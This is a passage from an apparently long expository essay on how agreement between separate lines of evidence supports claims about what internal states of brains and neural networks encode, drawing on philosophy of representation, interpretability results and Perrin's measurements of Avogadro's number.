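# How converging evidence can confirm what a system's internal states encode

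## What does it mean to say that an internal state encodes something?

Brains and artificial neural networks both contain quantities that change while they work, such as the firing rate of a nerve cell or a number that a program computes between input and output. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers often claim that such a quantity *encodes* something, for example a rat's place in a maze or whether the subject of a sentence is singular. Measuring the quantity doesn't by itself show what it encodes, so researchers test the claim indirectly. They use several methods with different assumptions and grow more confident when the methods agree. This agreement is called *converging evidence*. How much it can establish depends first on what is being claimed.

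An *internal variable* is a quantity inside a system that changes as the system runs. A *formal model* describes mathematically how internal variables change and affect one another, but not what they stand for. An *interpretation* is a hypothesis about what each value of an internal variable stands for. For example, equations for how a clock's wheels turn are a formal model, and "the angle of this wheel stands for the hour" is an interpretation. A *rival interpretation* is a different interpretation that also fits the evidence so far.

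Each layer of an artificial neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, puts the sums through a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The list that a layer computes for a given input is its *activation*. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with each input. Anyone with a copy of the network can record all of them exactly, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that one can give a complete low-level account of what the later layers compute and still learn very little about how they handle a property such as grammatical number.

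### Four claims in one word

Machine learning researchers often use "representation" to mean simply an activation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word for internal entities that stand for other things, as a pattern of activity might stand for Paris or for cats. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compared how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term, and doubted that even they could agree among themselves on one definition. They sorted existing definitions by four aspects: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it.

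The claim that a state encodes X can mean that the state correlates with X, that someone can read X out of it, that the system uses it as a measure of X, or that it stands for X even when it misrepresents X. This list includes usefulness under use, because that is mainly how usefulness matters for testing an interpretation, and treats the possibility of error separately.

Correlation is the least demanding account of encoding. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines it by probabilities: an item *a* in state F carries correlational information about *b* being in state G if and only if P(G*b* | F*a*) ≠ P(G*b*). That is, learning that *a* is in F changes the probability that *b* is in G. For example, forty-two rings in a trunk make it likely that the tree is forty-two years old. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) also uses tree rings, as a case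 of information that exists without any cognitive system to receive it. A single state can also correlate with many things. Baker and colleagues give the example of a simple cell in the primary visual cortex whose firing correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small element of texture. Correlation alone gives no reason to pick one of these as what the cell encodes.

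Shea therefore adds the condition that a system can exploit a correlation only if the probability shifts in the same direction, and for a single underlying reason, throughout the region in question. Suppose a certain green on meat is a sign of bacteria, and the same green on leaves happens to be a sign of a plant toxin. Someone who learns from bad meat to avoid the leaves is right by luck, because the color is a sign of danger for a different reason in each case.

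A state can correlate with X even if a particular reader cannot extract X from it, so whether X is readable depends on the reader. An encrypted file preserves all of its original contents, but no one can read them without the key. Baker and colleagues give the biological example of the retina, whose output contains information about which object is in view, but in a form that a simple decoder cannot use. The distinction also explains the purpose of a deep network's middle layers. No layer can contain more information about a picture than the picture itself, but a later layer can make that information much easier to extract.

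Harding's first criterion for representation, which she calls Information, does not separate correlation from readability in practice. A pattern of activations meets it when one can train a successful *probe*, a small model that predicts the property from the activations. The mutual information between a property Z and an activation *h* is I(Z;*h*) = H(Z) − H(Z|*h*), the amount by which knowing *h* reduces uncertainty about Z. A probe's expected loss can never fall below H(Z|*h*), so a low loss guarantees that the mutual information is high. A probe may still fail when the mutual information is high, because the information may be in a form it cannot decode.

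Information that can be read from a system's internal states may still go unused by the system. Baker and colleagues describe a task in which a subject watches moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the direction of single dots or clusters, but perhaps only a few of them contribute to the judgement. Neuroscientists single out the visual area MT because interventions there change a monkey's decisions. Harding's second criterion, Use, similarly requires that the system do its task worse when an intervention weakens the information an activation carries about the property and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

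A state can affect a system's behaviour without the system using it *as a measure of X*. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's visual system responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap at prey, but they still disagree about what the response represents. Shea proposes asking which correlation explains the frog's success without relying on a further correlation. The correlation between a visual cell's firing and little black things explains how frogs get fed only if we add that little black things tend to be food. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it without that addition. It therefore plays what Shea calls an unmediated role in the explanation, which in his account is enough for the cell to represent such objects.

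According to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), representations can be false, unlike information. Suppose two people reach for a cup, one of them wearing prism glasses that flip the image. As Baker and colleagues observe, both people's visual states carry the same amount of information about the scene, yet the one wearing the glasses reaches to the wrong side. A natural explanation is that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where the cup is, but a measure of correlation gives no basis for saying so. For Shea, it is central to the idea of content that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. For example, if the cells in a rat's hippocampus that track its location fire as they would somewhere else, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food.

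A system's causal use of a state does not by itself settle what the state stands for, or when it is in error. People often see faces in electric outlets. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do for the sake of argument, that the brain's face area responds to such an outlet exactly as it does to a face, and that the response affects behaviour in both cases. The response is wrong about the outlet if it stands for "face", but right in both cases if it stands for "face or face-like object". A record of when the response occurs cannot decide between these readings, because every apparent mistake fits the wider category. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. We can count the response to the outlet as an error if we assume that the task is to recognise other people, which matters to humans in a way that recognising face-like outlets does not.

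Harding's third criterion is that misrepresentation must be possible. In her hypothetical example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. BERT may still represent parts of speech, with activations that carry good information about nouns and verbs in general, even if its later layers process this one activation as they process those of verbs. To test the researcher's suggestion, Harding proposes shifting the activation towards "noun", changing nothing else, and checking whether the output improves.

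Some later work omits this criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, since its test of use already involves switching the internal representations of true and false. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. By contrast, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a small network that gives a wrong label after treating two inputs as the same, and finds it natural to say that the network misrepresents them. Whether a definition should list misrepresentation separately seems fairly minor, but anyone weighing evidence needs the idea. Otherwise, every mismatch between a state and X would refute the interpretation "this state stands for X", even when the mismatch was the system's own mistake.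 One therefore has to work out which mismatches are such mistakes.

### A network that counts brackets

Suppose a network reads a string of brackets one at a time and stores a number x, which starts at 0, rises by 1 at each "(" and falls by 1 at each ")". That rule is the whole formal model, and it doesn't specify what, if anything, x stands for.

x has at least three possible interpretations. It could stand for nesting depth, the number of brackets open at this point. It could stand for the number of closing brackets that actually appear later in the string to match the brackets now open. Or it could stand for position in the text, the number of characters so far. The table tracks all three through a balanced string and one that ends too early.

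| Whole string | Characters so far | x | Nesting depth | Closing brackets still owed | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | `(` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `(())` | `((` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `(())` | `(()` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| `(())` | `(())` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| `(()` | `(` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `(()` | `((` | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `(()` | `(()` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Position matches x as long as every bracket so far is an opening one. A researcher who recorded x only over such stretches could not tell whether it tracked position or depth. A single closing bracket separates the two, since position goes up and x goes down. This kind of difference is easy to find because it shows in the values of x on ordinary strings, so the researcher only needs to test the right ones.

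Depth and owed brackets are harder to distinguish. In a balanced string, every open bracket is closed later, so the two numbers are equal at every point, and recording from more balanced strings wouldn't help. The numbers differ only in unbalanced strings. In `(()`, for example, the first bracket never closes, and x, which is computed only by its rule, matches depth.

This seems to favor depth, but a defender of the other interpretation can reply that x is a forecast, and that the forecast is wrong on broken strings. The reply is legitimate because, in Shea's account, a state can represent something that played no part in causing it. He imagines a frog with a cell that responds to patches of light on the ground where prey is likely to land a moment later, and holds that the cell would represent the location of prey.

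So the values of x can't settle what it encodes, and we need evidence about how the network uses it. If the network's task is to label each bracket with its depth, the correlation between x and depth directly explains its success. If the task is to predict how the text continues, x helps because closing brackets are coming, and depth explains the success only given that writers usually close the brackets they open. Shea's test would then seem to favour the view that x encodes the brackets still owed. If the network's only task is to report whether the latest character was a closing bracket, x may have no effect on the output, even though it is perfectly correlated with depth and easy to read.

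Allowing that x can be wrong does not make every interpretation of it defensible. If x encoded position, it would be wrong from the first closing bracket onwards, so it could hardly explain why the network does well at anything that depends on position. Nor is an interpretation better just because it makes x correct on every string. "Opening brackets so far minus closing brackets so far" does this, even for `())(`, where x ends at 0 although one bracket is still open. But that phrase only puts the formal model into words, and like "face or face-like object", it means x could never be wrong.

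No evidence about x could distinguish between certain descriptions of what it encodes. Suppose "owed" meant only the number of closing brackets needed to close whatever is open. That number equals the depth on every string, well-formed or not, so neither recording x nor changing it could favour one description over the other.

Shea discusses a milder version of this problem, using a toy vehicle that rolls along a line until it reaches a charging point. One of its internal components correlates with the location of the power source, and equally well with the location of something worth reaching. These locations could differ in principle, but they never do in the vehicle's environment, just as nesting depth always equals the number of closing brackets still owed for a network that only receives balanced strings. Shea concludes that the content is indeterminate between the two, and he considers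 that much indeterminacy acceptable in such a simple system.

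## Why does the formal model leave the interpretation open?

The bracket network's one-line rule fitted several accounts of what x stands for, and many other systems also allow more than one interpretation. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) sets out the conditions an interpretation must meet if it treats a system's state as a belief about something outside the system. It points out that several different interpretations can meet these conditions for the same system.

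### Interpretation maps

The formal model is a *machine*, which consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible inputs and an update rule. The rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and an input. The model contains nothing about the outside world.

An interpreter of the machine first chooses a hidden variable, such as a coin's bias, and a model φ(s | h), which gives the probability of input s if the hidden variable has the value h. The interpreter then chooses an *interpretation map* ψ, which assigns each state of the machine a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden variable's values. Under this interpretation, a machine in state y assigns probability ψ(h | y) to the value h.

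These choices have to fit the machine, because beliefs should change with evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose the machine is in state y, receives input s and moves to state y′. If the hidden variable stays the same over time, the *consistency equation* is

ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = pred(s | y) × ψ(h | y′)

for every h and every move the machine can make. Here pred(s | y) is the probability that the machine in state y gives to receiving s next, which one gets by adding up ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) over all values of h. Dividing both sides by pred(s | y) turns the equation into Bayes' theorem, with ψ(h | y) as the belief before the input and ψ(h | y′) as the belief after it. In other words, there are two ways to find the new belief. One can apply Bayes' theorem to the old belief, or one can let the machine move and look up the belief that ψ assigns to its new state. The interpretation is consistent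 if both ways always give the same answer.

If a finite machine can move from any state to any other whatever input it receives, the only interpretations that pass this test assign the same belief to every state. But the test allows any belief after an input that the machine supposedly considered impossible, because Bayes' theorem doesn't define a new belief in that case. The test also doesn't compare beliefs with the real environment, so a machine can pass with beliefs that are completely wrong.

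Whether an interpretation of a machine is consistent is an empirical question, because we can measure the machine's update rule. But Virgo and colleagues stress that one machine may have several consistent, non-equivalent interpretations, and that nobody can tell them apart by looking only at the machine's internal dynamics.

### A machine that counts coin tosses

One of their examples is a machine that counts two kinds of input, which we can take to be heads and tails from tosses of a coin. Its state is a pair (m, n). Each head raises m by 1 and each tail raises n by 1. Let the hidden variable be p, the coin's chance of landing heads.

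Virgo and colleagues interpret the counts through the Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. The density of Beta(a, b) at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and its average is a/(a+b). If the counts start at zero, their interpretation assigns the belief Beta(m+1, n+1) to the state (m, n). The machine then begins with Beta(1, 1), under which every value of p is equally likely.

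A second interpretation assigns Beta(m+10, n+10) to the same state. Under this interpretation, the machine starts out fairly confident that the coin is close to fair, as if it had begun with no opinion and then seen nine heads and nine tails.

Both interpretations are consistent with Bayes' theorem, under which a head multiplies the density by p and so turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a+1, b). Under the first interpretation, a head should therefore turn Beta(m+1, n+1) into Beta(m+2, n+1), which is the belief that interpretation assigns to the new state (m+1, n). Under the second, a head should turn Beta(m+10, n+10) into Beta(m+11, n+10), which is again the belief that interpretation assigns to (m+1, n). Tails work the same way.

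Yet the machine's expectations differ under the two interpretations. The table shows its beliefs under each of them, and under a third, after a hypothetical run of 8 heads and 2 tails.

| Interpretation | Belief at (0, 0) | Belief at (8, 2) | Expected chance of heads at (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No initial opinion about p | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(9, 3) | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Initially confident that the coin is nearly fair | Beta(10, 10) | Beta(18, 12) | 18/30 = 0.60 |
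| One of two known coins is in use | Even odds | 729 to 1 for the coin that favours heads | 0.749 |

The third interpretation comes from another of their examples, a machine that stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. They interpret it as working out which of two coins is in use, one that lands heads three times in four or one that lands heads once in four. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail divides them by three, so six more heads than tails gives odds of 3^6, or 729, to 1. The difference can be calculated from the two counts, so this interpretation works for the counting machine too. At (8, 2) it predicts almost the same chance of heads as the first interpretation, which is about a bias that could have any value.

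Every possible starting opinion about p gives a consistent interpretation. Updating an initial distribution means multiplying it by p once for each head and by 1−p once for each tail, then rescaling the result so that it adds up to 1. Given the initial distribution, the counts are enough to calculate the result, so the machine's moves always match the updates.

More tosses therefore don't settle which interpretation is right. After 800 heads and 200 tails, the first two interpretations give expected chances of 0.799 and 0.794. The beliefs have moved closer together, but the counter would have moved the same way under either interpretation. The consistency equation does rule out some interpretations, such as Beta(2m+1, 2n+1), which counts each toss twice. Under that interpretation, the first head takes the machine from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(3, 1), but Bayes' theorem requires Beta(2, 1).

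### Does a rock run every program?

The interpretations of the coin counter agree about which states the machine has and how it moves between them. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that even a system's computational structure depends on how someone chooses to describe it. Shagrir reports in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that Putnam claimed, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them. Putnam was arguing against the theory that to have a mind is to run the right kind of computation. If a rock runs every computation, this theory implies that the rock has a mind.

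In a simplified form, his argument goes as follows.

1. A rock constantly receives heat, light and other influences from outside, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Call its states in four successive minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4.
2. We can group physical states however we like. Let A mean "r1 or r3" and B mean "r2 or r4".
3. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next. An automaton that alternates between two states goes through the same sequence.
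4. A system implements an automaton if some grouping of its physical states makes its history match the automaton's.
5. So the rock implements this automaton, and a different grouping would make it implement any other.

Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. He argued that being a symbol, such as a 0 or a 1, is a role that people assign, not a physical property. He also argued that a wall contains so much molecular movement that some pattern in it will match the structure of the program. So if a matching pattern is enough for computation, the wall is computing, and what it computes depends on who is describing it.

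Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that Putnam's proof fails because it relies on too weak an idea of implementation. The problem is step 4. Matching what happened in one run is not enough, because the system must also be such that it *would have* made the right moves from other states and with other inputs. For example, if the coin counter is at (8, 2) and the next toss is a head, a tail would have taken it to (8, 3). The rock does not meet this requirement. If someone had warmed it during the second minute, it would have entered some other physical state, and a grouping based only on r1 to r4 does not specify what that state is or what should follow it.

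In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied with a weaker claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, the sequence of states the automaton goes through as it runs a program. Requiring the system to change state correctly in other circumstances doesn't refute this, since the claim is only about one run. This matters for anyone who studies a network through recordings, because a single recorded run can match many automata, and only other inputs or interventions can show which of them the network would continue to match.

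In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) argue that some computational structure exists independently of any observer. Their interest is in consciousness, but the argument is more general. They accept that labels are arbitrary. One can read the same sequence of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock prices, and nothing about the voltages makes either reading correct. The analyst also chooses where the system begins and ends, which variables to track and which interventions to consider, though this choice can be wrong if it predicts effects that the interventions fail to produce. Once the analyst has chosen, Ma and Kanai argue, the system's responses to intervention determine the right level of detail at which to describe it. For instance, whether a certain voltage in a transistor opens the next gate is a fact about the device, even though calling that voltage "1"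 is a convention.

This seems to me a good answer to Putnam's rock, though Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different criteria for the right level of detail may select different levels. But it establishes only the structure of a computation, not what the states mean. Suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high means 1, the gate computes AND, and if high means 0, it computes OR. It would give the correct output under either description for all four combinations of inputs, including any that never occur. Shagrir raises a related problem for theories of implementation, which is that one system can implement several automata at the same time. The coin counter also passes the counterfactual test under all three interpretations in the table. Ma and Kanai don't claim to have fixed what a state stands for. They grant that semantic labels depend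 on an observer, and they leave open whether a system's environment or function helps to determine what it computes.

Even a perfect match between a system's internal structure and its surroundings might not settle what its internal states encode. In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, if a robot's internal state always determines what its sensors read, then its internal states have the same structure as the environment in a precise sense. They also hold that any assignment of meanings to those states is "inherently arbitrary", but this is a philosophical position and not part of the proof.

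### Two results about neural networks

Researchers can set any activation in a neural network to any value and see what happens, so they can run the counterfactual tests that Chalmers's reply calls for. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether these tests leave only one account of how a network works, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

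Their main example was a network trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested the two main strategies researchers use to explain networks.

The first strategy is to look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the network's output when it runs alone, and then work out what the circuit's neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways of treating its neurons as logic gates that agreed with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total. These counts exclude explanations that differed only by swapping 0 and 1, and any that would spread one gate over several neurons.

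The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's would under the same replacement. The share of replacements that give the right output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried only two by hand. They found both in the network, with 159 perfect ways to match them to groups of neurons.

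As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

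These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases that could rule out an explanation. The exact counts also depend on analysts' choices, such as which circuits to include. To see whether the problem persists at a larger scale, Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to toy tasks, but it isn't direct evidence about large language models. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether having many explanations is a problem. For someone who only wants to predict or control the network, any explanation that makes this possible may be good enough. But the explanations disagree about which algorithm the network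 runs or where it runs it, so they cannot all correctly describe its internal workings.

The second result is about how much freedom researchers have when they match a network to an algorithm. A variable in the algorithm rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers use an *alignment map* to translate a layer's activations into new variables. They then change one of these variables and translate the result back into activations. Most researchers use linear maps, which amount to choosing new axes for the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

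They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can perfectly match any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs on ordinary inputs. The result is therefore about what happens inside the network. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in each hidden layer. Each activation then identifies its input, from which the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. Another assumption is, roughly, that each layer can produce every possible output. After a change to the variable, the map can therefore always supply an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. So the map itself can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

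Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. In one, the model has to complete a sentence like "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Ann". Sutter and colleagues took untrained language models with random weights and found non-linear maps that matched them to an algorithm for this task with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

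This is close to Putnam's argument, with the alignment map in place of his grouping of physical states. But Sutter and colleagues' matches pass tests that involve interventions, whereas Putnam's grouping only has to fit what actually happened. Chalmers's requirement is therefore not enough if researchers can choose any map, and they also need a reason to restrict the maps. Requiring linear maps blocks the proof, but some networks appear to encode information non-linearly, and linear maps could miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy. They also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so a map's complexity may be informative even when its accuracy isn't.

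### Is there always a fact to find?

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that there may be no correct choice among rival translations of a language, whereas I have so far assumed that one of the rival interpretations is correct and we just can't tell which. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his best-known example. A linguist is with a speaker of an unknown language when a rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits the speaker's agreement or disagreement in each situation just as well, because whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of one.

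The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would seem to show that the word means the whole animal. Quine replied that this assumes we have already translated "is the same as" correctly. If the phrase actually means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker who uses "gavagai" for rabbit parts would also say "yes".

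Noam Chomsky objected that this is the ordinary situation in science. Evidence never singles out one theory in physics either, and we don't conclude that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation has a further problem. Even if we settled on one theory of physics, and with it all the physical facts, different translations would still fit those facts. Quine thought that physical facts determine every other fact, and that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are about how people are disposed to speak. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. He still thought we could translate in practice, choosing "rabbit" because it makes communication go more smoothly.

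One objection is that Quine's conclusion would also apply to our own words, so we wouldn't know what we ourselves mean. This objection has some force for human speakers, but very little for a coin counter, which has no knowledge of its own meaning. Daniel Dennett has replied to Quine by comparing interpretation to code-breaking, where a long message rarely has two good solutions.

I think Quine's conclusion is plausible for the coin counter on its own. If its update rule is all there is to know about it, it is hard to see what could make it true that it started with Beta(1, 1) and not Beta(10, 10). But a real device also has surroundings, a history and a purpose, and many philosophers and scientists think that these supply the missing facts. On Shea's account, for example, a state's content helps to explain the system's success. Virgo and colleagues leave open that a designer's intention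 or natural selection could favour one interpretation. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) later describe beliefs as something an observer attributes to a system, so two observers may attribute different ones. The attribution depends on the goal the observer takes the system to have, which can reflect an engineer's specification or a hypothesis about how an organism evolved.

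Suppose someone connects the counter to a coin and uses its output to control a device that buys tickets worth £1 if the next toss is a head. The counter's states then relate to coin tosses, whereas the same counter connected to a door could be counting people who enter and leave. If the device will pay up to 60p at (8, 2), this favours the second interpretation over the first, although a cautious buyer who expected heads with probability 0.75 might also stop at 60p. If we also learn that the maker designed the counter for coins that are almost always close to fair, and set its prices to break even on average, the second interpretation explains both the design and the prices.

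Facts like these still can't separate every pair of interpretations. No environment contains rabbits without undetached rabbit parts, so neither evolution nor learning could have favoured a response to one over a response to the other. Nesting depth and the number of brackets needed to close all the open ones are another such pair. A researcher can hope to find out whether the counter encodes a 0.75 or 0.60 probability of heads, because the two probabilities justify different bets. If two interpretations make no difference inside or outside the system, more evidence won't help to choose between them.

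## Why does agreement between separate lines of evidence support an interpretation?

One method rarely settles which interpretation is right, because its result depends on assumptions that may be false. A *line of evidence* is a method together with the assumptions it needs and the result it gave. For example, one researcher might record a cell in a rat's brain and find that it fires in the north corner of a box. Another might stimulate the cell and find that the rat behaves as if it were in that corner. The first result could be misleading if the cell responds to speed and the rat happened to run faster in the north corner. The second could be misleading if the current spread to other cells. But neither problem would produce the other experiment's result.

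This reasoning is an *argument from coincidence*:

1. Several lines of evidence agree on an interpretation.
2. If the interpretation is true, they are likely to agree on it.
3. If the interpretation is false, they are unlikely to agree on it.
4. So their agreement favours the interpretation.

Researchers can observe whether premise 1 holds. Premise 2 requires methods that work fairly well, since bad methods may disagree even when the interpretation is true. Premise 3 is usually the hardest to defend, because it concerns all the ways the interpretation could be false. Mayo (1986), in *Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence*, writes the second and third premises as P(e | H) is high and P(e | not H) is very low, where e is the evidence and H the hypothesis. The conclusion is only that H has become more probable, so H could still be improbable.

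### Whewell, Perrin and Hacking

In the nineteenth century, William Whewell gave a very confident form of this argument. He used the term *consilience of inductions* for cases in which a hypothesis devised for one class of facts also fits a quite different class. Newton's theory of gravity, for instance, explains both the orbits of the planets and the tides. In a passage in *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning*, he argues that rules from unconnected sources can only "leap to the same point" if the truth lies there. This claim is stronger than premise 3, which allows for the occasional accident. According to Coko, many nineteenth-century writers held the more modest view that such a coincidence would be improbable.

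According to *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (2022), Whewell's idea differs considerably from what later writers mean by "consilience". Many later examples involve measuring the same thing in several ways. The best known is the French physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. In 1900 some scientists still doubted that molecules were real. If molecules weren't real, there was no such number, and no obvious reason for different ways of calculating it to give similar answers.

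Perrin suspended tiny grains of resin in water and counted them under a microscope. Such grains never stop jiggling, which is known as Brownian motion. If collisions with water molecules cause the jiggling, the grains should become sparser with height in the same way as the air in the atmosphere, and

N = RT × ln(n₀/n) / (m × g × h).

Here n₀/n is the number of grains at one level divided by the number at a height h above it, m is a grain's mass minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the temperature and R is a known constant for gases. In his most careful series, Perrin counted 13,000 grains and found that their concentration fell by about half with every 0.03 mm of height. He calculated m as about 8.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg from the grains' size and density, which he had measured. At 20 °C, the formula gives N ≈ 7.0 × 10²³, and Perrin's more exact figure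 was 7.05 × 10²³.

A calculation from radioactivity used neither grains nor a microscope. Ernest Rutherford had found that a gram of radium emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ alpha particles a second, and that each is a helium atom. Radium that has built up its usual decay products emits four times as many. James Dewar had measured that such radium produces 0.37 cubic millimetres of helium per gram each day. Dividing the number of atoms by the amount of gas in moles gives N ≈ 7.1 × 10²³.

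The table shows some of the values that Perrin had collected by 1909.

| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6 |
| Brownian motion: how grains thin out with height | 7.05 |
| Brownian motion: how far grains move in a given time | 7.15 |
| Brownian motion: how far grains rotate | 6.5 |
| Speed of ions in water | 6 to 15 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |
| Electric charge carried by alpha particles | 6.2 |
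| Rate at which radium decays | 7.05 |
| Helium produced by radium | 7.1 |
| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |

Perrin later wrote that this agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty" (quoted in Chemistry World's *Questioning the purpose of science*).

In *Microscopes*, the philosopher Ian Hacking applied the argument to dense bodies, small dots that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. The dots might have been real parts of the platelet or artefacts, meaning marks that the instrument creates. Richard Skaer, Hacking's teacher in the laboratory, put slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid of lettered squares, so that he could find the same spot again, and photographed them with an electron microscope. He then stained the slices and photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that the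 stained material gives off. The dots appeared in the same arrangement in both sets of pictures. Skaer had expected to show that they were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes.

The two microscopes rely on almost entirely different physical processes, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same false pattern. He also noted that the grid gives a reason to trust microscopes. Its makers draw it large, letters included, and shrink it photographically, so they know what a working microscope should show.

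People could accept that dense bodies existed without knowing what they were, which limits what we can learn from the example about interpretation. Two methods may both pick out the same nerve cell as important for a task without showing what it encodes. To support an interpretation, the lines of evidence have to agree on what the internal variable stands for, though their results don't have to look similar. Hacking was interested in whether we really *see* through a microscope, but *Experience Generalized* (2025) argues that an instrument only needs a physical connection to its object from which we can infer the object's properties.

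### How much agreement is worth

The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if the interpretation is true, divided by its probability if the interpretation is false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of the interpretation after seeing the result (the posterior odds) equal the odds before seeing it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

With two results, E₁ and E₂, the rule needs the probability of getting both. This is easy to calculate if the results are *conditionally independent*, which means that once it is fixed whether H is true, learning one result does not change the probability of the other. In that case P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H), and the same holds for "not H". Therefore

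posterior odds = prior odds × [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H)] × [P(E₂ | H) / P(E₂ | not H)].

If the two methods have a fault in common, the results are not conditionally independent, and multiplying the ratios will usually overstate the evidence.

In an illustration with invented numbers, an internal variable has 20 equally likely candidate meanings, so each starts with a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Two lines of evidence point to the same candidate. Each had a 0.7 probability of pointing to that candidate if it is the right one, and a 0.05 probability if it is not. Each likelihood ratio is therefore 0.7/0.05 = 14, and together they multiply the odds by 196. The resulting odds are 196 to 19, a probability of about 91%.

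Agreement is weaker evidence when the candidate is a familiar label, such as "face", that researchers tend to choose when a result is unclear. If each line of evidence points to that label with probability 0.3 even when it is false, each likelihood ratio is only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Agreement then raises the probability that the label is correct from 5% to only about 22%.

| Chance that a line names the candidate when it is false | Likelihood ratio | After one line | After two | After three |
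|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 44 | 70% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 42% | 91% | 99.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 11% | 22% | 40% |

Each line of evidence gives the right answer 70% of the time in all three rows, but its mistakes are distributed differently. In the top row they are spread evenly over the 19 wrong candidates, and in the bottom row they all fall on the familiar label. A method's overall accuracy therefore doesn't determine how strongly its agreement with another method supports an answer. That also depends on how often the method gives that particular answer when that answer is wrong.

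### Precision and advance prediction

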